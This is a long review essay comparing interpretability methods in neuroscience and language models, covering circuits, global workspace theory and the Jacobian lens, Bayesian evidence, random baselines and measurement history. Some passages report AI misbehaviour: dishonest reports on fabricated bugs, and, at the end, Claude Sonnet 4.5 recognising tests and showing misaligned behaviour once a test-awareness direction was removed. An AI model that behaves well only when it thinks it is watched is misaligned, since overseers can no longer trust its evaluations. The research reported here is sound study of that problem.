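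The silencing experiment alone would have suggested that Nif stores part of the song. The lesion alone could wrongly suggest that Nif plays no part in the song, because HVC had adjusted by the time the song recovered, and Nif may still contribute in a healthy bird. The researchers could interpret the two results only because they had also recorded from HVC.

A language model's weights don't adjust after an ablation, so disruption of this kind won't wear off. Yavuz found what looks like an example in Qwen3-0.6B when it answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they apparently supplied a constant signal that later layers needed, much as Nif did for HVC. An experimenter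 who had only set the neurons to zero might have concluded that they stored facts about capitals.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that the algorithm matters more than its exact location. Many settings can produce the same rhythm in a lobster's stomach, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a comparable finding in language models. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit through the training of Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the individual heads in the circuit changed. This is a good defence when researchers have tested the algorithm separately from its location. It doesn't answer the XOR result, in which two different algorithms passed the same causal test. Finding a familiar component also doesn't prove that the network is performing a familiar computation. Bayat Makou's team cite work from 2026 in which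 the same name-mover head received quite different signals depending on how the sentence was worded.

Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in different ways that give identical predictions. The comparison is too favorable to circuits, because two circuits give different predictions about what will happen when someone cuts an edge that only one of them contains.

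For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a circuit is the only explanation. Yavuz could change a model's answer from Scar to Simba without knowing whether changing other neurons would have had the same effect, and the change was easy to verify. It matters more to someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because after one circuit is deleted, another may still produce the same behaviour, or self-repair may restore it. Mahale is concerned with the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. If one competent analyst traces a decision to early layers and another traces it to late ones, a regulator can't rely on either report, even if both circuits predict the decision correctly.

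## The global workspace in brains and in language models

Global workspace theory describes how a whole system is organised, whereas a circuit, such as the one that chooses "Mary" over "John", explains a single task. According to the theory, information becomes available for reasoning and speech by entering one small shared store. Neuroscientists have tested the theory with scanners and electrodes, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic tested a version of it in language models.

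### Competition, broadcast and ignition

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). In his account, the brain consists of many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work at the same time and mostly in isolation. They compete to put information into a shared *workspace* that holds very little at once. The workspace then *broadcasts* its contents to all the processors, so the person can talk about them or use them in a plan.

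The limit on the workspace could explain why people miss obvious things. In one experiment, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking among the players. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains that, according to global workspace theory, information about the gorilla may lose the competition to enter the workspace.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned the idea of a global workspace into a theory about neurons. Their workspace consists of cells with long axons, which are densest in the frontal and parietal lobes. Information enters it by *ignition*, in which activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads across the brain. The response to a very faint image stays in the visual areas and dies away, but a slightly stronger image triggers ignition about a quarter of a second later. An image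 exactly at the threshold should produce a large response on some trials and a small one on others, with few responses in between.

Research on the global workspace concerns access to information. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience feels like. Experimenters usually rely on people's reports, which measure access and may be a poor proxy for feeling. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that some researchers think workspace theory explains only access, while its proponents answer that global availability is central to what people mean by experience.

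Even as a theory of access, global workspace theory is loosely specified. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a network that meets the theory's functional criteria with just two outer neurons and a small workspace. It also notes that nobody has a formal procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary system has a workspace. Experimenters therefore have to test narrower predictions about particular brain areas and times.

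### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium published the largest such test in *Nature* in 2025. It compared workspace theory with *integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Tononi's theory identifies consciousness with how much the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. Its supporters expect to find this mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and registered their predictions in advance.

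The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image appeared in one of three orientations and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Roughly 120 participants were in fMRI scanners, about 100 were in MEG machines, and the rest were epilepsy patients with electrodes that surgeons had placed inside their skulls for medical reasons.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
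|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode the image? | Frontal cortex as well as visual areas. They could decode its category there, but not which way it faced. | The back of the brain. Confirmed. |
| When are those areas active? | In bursts when the image appears and again when it disappears. The second burst was mostly missing. | For as long as the image is visible. Confirmed in some areas. |
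| Which areas synchronise? | Frontal and visual areas, briefly. Partly confirmed. | Areas at the back of the brain, throughout. Not found. |

Both sides defended their theories by citing the limits of the instruments. Supporters of workspace theory argued that frontal neurons with different preferences are mixed together, so a method that averages over many neurons could fail to detect which way an image faced. Supporters of integrated information theory said that few electrodes were in the early visual areas, where their theory predicted the synchrony that was not found.

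Both replies are reasonable, since surgeons choose where electrodes go and the electrodes cover the brain unevenly. The missing second burst is harder to attribute to the instruments, because they recorded a response when the image appeared. Dehaene's side suggested that people may have stopped attending to the image by then, so its disappearance never entered the workspace. That may be right, but the registered prediction did not include this exception.

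The experiment also left open the main question of what separates the things people see from the things they miss. Participants could see every image clearly, so the results show only where the brain carries information about things people see.

### The Jacobian lens

To look for a workspace in a language model, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from reportability. They wanted to find activations that dispose a model to say a particular word at some point, even if it isn't about to say it. Their instrument, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the model's final vectors:

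J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a *Jacobian*, a table showing how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number at layer ℓ. The team averaged these tables over positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, they calculated

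lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the vector and W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for tokens. The result is a ranked list of words.

The lens also gives each token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors could together reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the *J-space* as the set of points that can be reached by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, in positive amounts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation.

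The main intervention swaps two concepts:

h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are two J-lens vectors, c lists how much of each the activation contains, and σ exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French" ends up with 0.5 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French", and the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

### Spanish, French and spiders

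In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal representations. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and its answer for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

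This looks much like the theory's division between accessible information and automatic processing. However, the team made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage kept its original activations, and the model could have used them to continue in Spanish. It could also have used them to name the language, and apparently did not, so the contrast between the two tasks is real. But the experiment doesn't show that the model would still write Spanish if the team made the swap throughout the text.

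Another experiment did use a swap at every position. To write text in lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has used. When Claude continued such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space. When it had to say how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed an answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where Claude broke its lines, but this result is less informative, because both counts were nearly absent from the J-space during that task and swapping them changed almost nothing there. The better evidence is that the count entered the J-space only when Claude had to report it.

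The team also tested reasoning. When Claude was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contained "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time.

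*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In it, Dehaene and Naccache call swapping the contents of a workspace "a dream for neuroscientists". Kim and colleagues did something similar in flies by using a laser to change the animal's sense of direction, but nobody can exchange one concept for another in a human brain.

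### Which results follow from the selection

Gurnee's team chose J-lens vectors for their effect on words, then found that the vectors also had four other properties associated with a workspace. They describe this as rather surprising, but it is less surprising for any property that the selection made likely.

The best evidence comes from splitting a concept's representation into its J-space part and the rest, then swapping each part separately. The representations were built without the lens. The last column shows the results when the concept was also prevented from re-entering the J-space.

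| Test | J-space part (%) | The rest (%) | The rest, with J-space fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model had chosen | 59 | 5 | 0 |
| Answering a two-step question | 61 | 28 | 6 |

(For naming, a swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. For two-step questions, the new answer had to come first.)

The naming result largely follows from the selection, because "the rest" is what remains after removing directions that promote words, so it was bound to be worse at producing them. The two-step result doesn't follow in the same way, because a direction that promotes "ant" need not make the model say "6". A later part of the network has to use the concept to find the number of legs. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the result isn't explained by the vector for "ant"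 already containing a little "6". The J-space part also did better than the rest although it accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation.

Broadcast is more doubtful. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. But Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, point out in their commentary that a direction that changes the final output in many contexts must have strong effects on the layers in between. They argue that we should expect the lens to pick out vectors with large internal effects, even if each produces them in a different way.

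*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens is biased towards directions whose effects are both large and consistent across contexts and distances in the text. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 points in every context, while another raises it by 10 in half of them and lowers it by 10 in the other half. Their average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens picks up the first and misses the second, even though the second has a larger effect in every context. The paper also shows that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variation in activations, large or small. The J-space's small share is therefore a finding about Claude, not a result of the averaging, although limiting the J-space to 25 vectors also keeps the share small.

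The averaging may also give some positions more weight than others. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest Jacobians mostly describe a position's effect on itself or involve a few particular positions, and treats the others as noise. "Words the model might say later" could then be mostly words it is about to say. The main results from Gurnee's team held up when they restricted the lens to the current position or to later ones, which partly answers this concern.

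A useful baseline would be a set of directions that have no connection to words but affect later layers as strongly and consistently as the J-lens vectors do. If swapping along those directions redirected reasoning just as well, reportability would explain little of why swapping along the J-lens vectors works. The team's controls include random directions, directions from individual neurons and a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. None of these match the J-lens vectors in the size of their effects on later layers.

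Flexible use depends less on the selection, but the evidence for it is mixed. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, as would happen if four different processes used the same representation. That example was among the best cases. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. The results were especially poor for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

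Gurnee and colleagues tested the division between flexible and automatic processing more broadly by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position. Performance on two-step questions fell to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a review was positive hardly changed. Performance on translation and trivia questions fell below that of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

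The trivia result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because recalling a fact seems about as automatic as recognising it among several options. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space could never be false. The theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before deleting anything.

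One experiment tested the prediction that, if silent reasoning uses the same representations as speech, changing what a model would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty when asked to pause mid-task. In later tests without a pause, its dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting ethics-related J-lens directions raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score unchanged at 0.25. In a second test, which used role-play, deletion reversed a smaller share of the improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive. Training on honest text might improve honesty even if the workspace account is wrong, so the deletion result in the first test supports that account more strongly than the improvement itself does.

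### How many concepts fit

A global workspace should have a very small capacity. People can usually keep three or four separate items in working memory, whereas Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once. To get this estimate, they added vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until another vector improved it no more than a random direction would.

This count depends heavily on the lens's vocabulary, in which every direction belongs to a single token. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" can each have their own direction, so the lens may count one thought about a dog several times. Dehaene and Naccache think the count is too high for this reason. The lens also has no single entry for a concept such as "prompt injection", which is two tokens, and it may miss other concepts entirely. Butlin's group warn that the lens could therefore underestimate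 capacity.

The team then tried a more functional test, in which Claude read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space contained about six of the words Claude had already read at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the J-space after Claude had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. The J-space evidently held the category, spread across many tokens. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

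The range from one to 25 comes from different ways of counting, so comparing any of these figures directly with human memory would be misleading. The finding that new categories displace old ones is better evidence of limited capacity. Competition was weaker in another test, where Claude could hold two simple concepts at once but had difficulty combining one with several steps of arithmetic.

### Ignition without loops

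Dehaene and Naccache's first draft objected that Anthropic had not shown ignition. The team responded with an experiment on ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector for a country with a mixture of two countries:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They gradually raised α from 0 to 1, so that the word changed from country B to country A. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with α. From a little over a third of the way through the model onward, it stayed close to one country as α rose, then jumped to the other. At the most ambiguous mixture, some sentences produced one country and some the other, much as people sometimes see a faint image and sometimes miss it. They measured the jump without the J-lens, so it is also independent evidence that something changes at that depth.

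A sharp jump doesn't require competition for a shared store, though. Suppose each layer takes the share p in favour of one country and returns

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

A share of 0.55 becomes 0.60 after one layer, then 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96, so repeating a mild preference is enough to produce an almost all-or-none result. In Claude, the whole activation showed the jump, and the J-space differed only in developing it somewhat sooner. Gurnee's team also cite earlier work that found similar boundaries in the middle layers of other models.

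The experiment also tested a choice between two strong signals, whereas the classic brain experiments test whether one weak signal enters the workspace at all. Dehaene and Naccache would prefer to show a model an image at increasing contrast and check whether the J-space activates suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. As a baseline, *The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes comparing transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which lack the attention that lets any position send information to any later one. If Mamba showed equally sharp transitions, such transitions would be poor evidence of broadcasting.

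In the brain, loops between distant areas keep the contents of the workspace active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues argue that successive layers can serve the same function for a limited number of steps, and that a model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache accept both as partial substitutes. They still see the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference, because much of the evidence on sleep, anaesthesia and coma concerns what the brain does without any task.

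Some experimental transformers do contain loops, passing activations through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to three of them and found that it can easily mislead. In one, Huginn, the number of active concepts seemed to grow steadily from loop to loop, as if the workspace were filling up. When the researchers fitted a separate lens to each loop, the count instead rose and then fell within each loop. Much of the apparent growth came from how close a layer was to the lens's target point.

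A similar effect could explain why Claude's J-space looks empty in the first third of the layers, since they are the furthest from the output. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the emptiness is real. The looped models also raise doubts about selectivity. In Ouro-2.6B, a passage's language was easier to read from the J-space when the task required it. In a version of the model with further training on reasoning, the language was easy to read whether or not the task required it.

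### What outside researchers accepted

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research and think it meets their criterion for global availability. This result supports their own theory, but they also proposed tests that the J-space could fail. One adapts a procedure from animal learning in which a delay separates a signal from the event it predicts. In people, learning across the delay seems to require awareness. In Anthropic's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with other words in between. Early results suggest that deleting the J-space makes Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap is long, but not when there is no gap.

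Butlin and colleagues are more cautious, and separate three claims that are easily confused when people use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms carry all the contents forward. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. For example, some attention heads pass on J-space vectors better than other vectors on average, but each head might carry only part of the space. The strongest claim is that there are also separate specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast, and Gurnee's team don't claim to have found those.

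This seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Most of the swaps would still work even if arithmetic and storytelling each had their own reportable representations and never affected each other. Nobody has yet explained what causes information to enter the J-space, so researchers can't tell whether one mechanism selects its contents or many do.

Replication on other models matters because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic also asked for a commentary, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he concludes that the lens is finding something significant "whether or not it is analogous to a global workspace". He grants that the analogy led to useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known. Smaller projects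 test the lens more than the theory. For example, *JLence*, an independent version of the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, compares its Jacobians with the measured effects of small changes to the activations. The two agree to within about 2 per cent.

Later work has also tested how much structure the J-space contains. A list with "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space records this. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) intervened on J-space directions and found no sign that models use them to assign such roles. Control interventions in the same experiment had effects, so the method could detect one. In two of the three models, pushing along the same directions changed the model's answers about roles, which shows again that being able to change a report is weak evidence about the process behind it. People can consciously distinguish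 "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so a full counterpart to the human workspace would have to include something that this lens doesn't capture.

None of these experiments can show whether a model feels anything. Deleting part of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but Gurnee and colleagues found the same change when Claude described a person waiting by the phone for dreaded news. The J-space seems to help the model write about experience in general, whether attributed to itself or to someone else, so the change may not mean that Claude's descriptions of itself had reported something real.

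## How much a measurement should raise confidence in a mechanism

Theories predicted both the torus in grid cells and the sudden jumps in Claude's activations, but other mechanisms could also have produced them. A successful prediction should raise confidence in a mechanism only to the extent that the result is more likely under that mechanism than under the alternatives.

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Suppose someone gives a theory a probability of p before a test. Let a be the probability of the test's result if the theory is true, and b the probability of the same result if a rival is true instead. After the test, the theory's probability should be

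p a / (p a + (1 − p) b)

The three examples in the table are invented, and each starts from a p of 0.30.

| Invented result | a | b | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory passes a test that its rival would often pass | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| The theory passes after researchers add controls that the rival would usually fail | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| An insensitive tool finds no effect | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

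The theory does equally well in the first two examples, so the difference between them comes entirely from b. In the third, the tool detects a real effect only 20 per cent of the time and reports a false one 5 per cent of the time, so it will probably find nothing whether or not the theory is true. For the same reason, Lashley's failure to find a local memory trace was weak evidence. If the tool in the third example had found the effect, the probability would have risen to 0.63.

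Repeating a weak test may add little evidence. If the effect is too small for the tool to register, the tool will miss it every time, and the tenth null result adds almost nothing to the first. Ten null results would bring the probability down to 0.07 if they were independent.

How much a result should raise confidence in a theory also depends on which rivals people have thought of. Suppose that in the second example 0.20 of the initial 0.70 belongs to a mechanism that nobody has proposed, and that this mechanism would pass the test as often as the theory. The final probability is then 0.54 instead of 0.79. If two explanations predict every result equally well, no result can change the ratio of their probabilities. This is the difficulty with competing circuits in a language model, because if ten incompatible circuits start out equally probable and pass every test equally well, none of them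 can end up above 0.10.

Nobody can put an exact figure on p for a real theory of memory or reasoning, but researchers can often estimate b by running their whole analysis on something that certainly lacks the mechanism.

### A dead salmon in a scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling, a task they later gave to human volunteers. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 1,000. They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

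A scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of one in 1,000, pure noise would make about 130 of them appear active. Some apparent activity was therefore almost certain, and a and b were both close to 1. Ignoring small clusters, as many researchers did, may not solve the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which noise nearly always produced clusters of ten voxels or more at a somewhat looser threshold. Proper corrections account for the number of tests, either by limiting the chance of any false positive in the scan or by limiting the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Bennett's team found no active voxels in the salmon with either kind of correction, even when they raised the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

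All the major software packages already offered these corrections, but 67 of the 260 fMRI papers that Bennett's team checked in the 2008 volumes of *NeuroImage* had not used one, and neither had 33 of 42 posters at a conference. The corrections also hide some real effects, because they set a stricter threshold. And they address only one alternative explanation, noise. Voxels that pass the corrected test in a living volunteer may still be responding to faces, or to the volunteer being more alert, rather than to the emotion in the photograph.

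Maxime Méloux, who had led the count of explanations for the XOR network, and his colleagues apply the lesson to AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Their counterpart of the salmon is a network with random weights. They propose analysing many randomised copies of a network in the same way as the trained one, then calculating

p-value = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

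One test used probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better on any layer of the trained model than on 100 randomised copies. When probes read parts of speech instead, they did better on the trained model than on the randomised copies only at the middle layers.

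The other layers may still contain the information, because the test measures only what training added. Like the untrained Othello network, a randomised BERT preserves some information about its input, so a probe can still learn that "terrible" usually appears in bad reviews.

The choice of baseline matters too. In another experiment, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. The team kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers accounted for about 38 per cent. The last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they contribute something. If the team had compared the trained layers only with guessing, they would have attributed to those layers the location information already in the word vectors.

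Méloux's team calls this test a low bar. It can show that training made a difference, but two incompatible accounts of what training produced may both pass. Earlier experiments with random baselines for sparse autoencoders had the same limit.

### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

A baseline can't fully make up for an instrument that takes for granted the theory it is meant to test. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes activations as sums of a few directions because its designers built it to, so the fact that it returns such directions is no evidence that networks store concepts that way. As the comparison with intelligence tests showed, physicists had a version of this problem with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang traces how they dealt with it in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on it, lays out the circle. To infer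 the temperature X from something visible, such as the height Y of a column of mercury, a physicist needs a law

X = f(Y)

To check the law, the physicist would have to know X already.

Makers marked every thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, so all types agreed at those points, but they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

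In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer liquid gave the right temperature by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 with mercury and 33.7 with alcohol. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best choice. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808, and nobody could check it without an accurate thermometer.

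In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that needed almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, he reasoned, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 360.5 in one kind of crystal glass and 354 in ordinary glass. Two air thermometers that Regnault had filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

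Regnault's own results had discredited mercury thermometers at high temperatures, but he still used them to correct for the small amount of air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. This was reasonable because the correction was small and mercury was reliable enough at the temperatures in the tubes. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. An episode of The HPS Podcast with him describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct that position. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took another such step by using the new theory of heat to define temperature independently of any particular substance. Physicists could then correct the air thermometer itself.

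Measurements can agree and still be inaccurate. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Regnault had no final proof and had to judge when the agreement was good enough. If two types of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed with each other, he could not have used the test to decide which to trust.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start is much the same test as Regnault's, and many latents fail it. The fly's compass is an example of the later steps. The ring theory gave experimenters a reason to look for a single bump, and they then used laser measurements to correct the theory's assumptions about how the neurons connect. This worked because the calcium sensor doesn't depend on the ring theory, so it would have shown two bumps, or none, if that was what the fly had.

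### From a recording to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists and AI researchers move from observations to claims about mechanisms. It proposes one principle about measurement, which applies throughout, and five about inference.

| What researchers should ask | Example |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion depend on how we measured? | The effect of activation patching can change with the choice of corrupted input. |
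| Are we studying the right object, such as a neuron, a group of neurons or a circuit? | Details of a task were decodable from a group of neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex even without the neurons individually tuned to them. |
| Does the system use the information, or merely contain it? | The category of an image is decodable from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. |
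| What does the part do, beyond having some effect? | A finch's song fell apart when researchers silenced Nif but recovered after they destroyed it. |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | Two halves of a mouse's brain can each restore a planned movement in the other. |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | The algorithm for choosing "Mary" stayed stable during training while the individual heads changed. |

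The mouse experiment shows how much a well-chosen intervention can add to recordings. In 2016 Nuo Li, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons in the front of the cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have been holding the plan by itself, both might have been holding copies, or each might have depended on the other. When the team briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. Recordings alone would have looked much the same under all three arrangements, but only the second, in which both sides hold copies, predicted the results of the two interventions well.

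Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go back and forth between the principles rather than treat them as a checklist, because a finding about organisation may show that the researchers started with the wrong object. They add that a mechanism found in a model of proteins or of human choices is only a hypothesis about real proteins or people, and someone has to test it on them.

### Whether the steps are sufficient

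Following all six steps would have prevented many of the mistakes described so far, but it would not guarantee a correct mechanism, most simply because a wrong explanation may also pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches off one part, the other still gives the right output. The circuit through A and the circuit through B are therefore both faithful, and preferring the simplest one doesn't help because they are equally simple.

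A different intervention can distinguish the accounts in this case. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the account based on B alone fails to predict. Setting B to 1 instead gives the same output, which the account based on A alone fails to predict, so only the account that includes both parts fits both results. This supports Hu's emphasis on designing interventions around rival explanations. But the researcher knew which intervention to try because there were only two parts. In a language model with thousands, backup routes may operate only for certain inputs, and nobody has a general way to find the intervention that distinguishes the rival explanations.

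The steps also don't show how strongly a result supports a theory. An experimenter who uses an intervention to show that a network "uses" a piece of information has taken the same step whether a false theory would pass that test 60 per cent of the time or 1 per cent. Hu and colleagues rightly warn that results depend on measurement choices, but they don't make establishing a baseline a separate step. It probably should be one, since Méloux's team cites proofs that existing methods for matching a network to an algorithm can succeed even on random networks.

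Whether all the steps are necessary depends on the claim. Showing that a particular neuron carries out a particular operation requires most of them. But we can sometimes be very confident about what a system computes before anyone has examined its internal workings.

### Three-colour vision

Colour vision is the best example. In 1802 Thomas Young suggested that the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor, since no point on the retina could hold a separate one for every colour. In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell tested how people match colours and found that a person with normal vision can match any light by adjusting the amounts of three others, although sometimes one of the three has to be added to the light being matched. Two are enough only for some people with colour blindness.

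This is strong evidence because of how the arithmetic works. If the eye has three kinds of receptor, it reduces any light to three numbers:

L, M, S

Two lights look the same if all three numbers agree, so finding a match means solving three equations by adjusting the amounts of three lights. If there were four numbers to match, three adjustable lights would usually fail, and if there were only two, two lights would be enough. The rival theories therefore predict different results, so b is small.

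Nobody could check this in the receptors until 1964. That year William Marks, Edward MacNichol and colleagues, and separately Paul Brown and George Wald, shone narrow beams of light through single *cones*, the cells that detect colour, and measured which wavelengths each one absorbed. They found three types, a number few people doubted by then.

Colour-matching experiments can't show whether the eye has three simple receptors or three channels that compare colours, such as red against green. If two lights produce the same L, M and S cone responses, they also produce the same values of L + M, L − M and S − L − M, and the reverse is also true. Ewald Hering proposed opposed pairs of colours in the 1870s, and physiologists later found neurons beyond the cones that make roughly this kind of comparison. It took recordings from cells to show that both theories were partly right, about different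 stages of colour vision.

Colour matching measures how many independent signals affect behaviour, and the eye may contain more types of cone than that. Some women inherit genes for four types. In 2010, Gabriele Jordan, John Mollon and colleagues tested 24 women likely to have four, but only one made the finer distinctions that four independent signals would allow.

Behaviour is much weaker evidence for a mechanism when a rival mechanism predicts it equally well. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicts new participants' choices better than traditional psychological models do. But critics found that it sometimes predicts accurately even without a description of the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that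 it reasons about the task as people do. Serre and Pavlick make the same point with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted planetary positions well from a false account of how the planets move.

### Judging tools by what they are good for

Some AI researchers think interpretability should not be judged by whether it finds true mechanisms. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his team explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now work on problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI, and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which have an objective score and stand in for the real goal. They try simple methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and develop new ones only if those fail.

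Their own experience supports this. They spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and say that they learned far more from testing whether the latents were useful. They also point to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero. The model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers didn't need a circuit diagram to discover that the zero was misleading. When they subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

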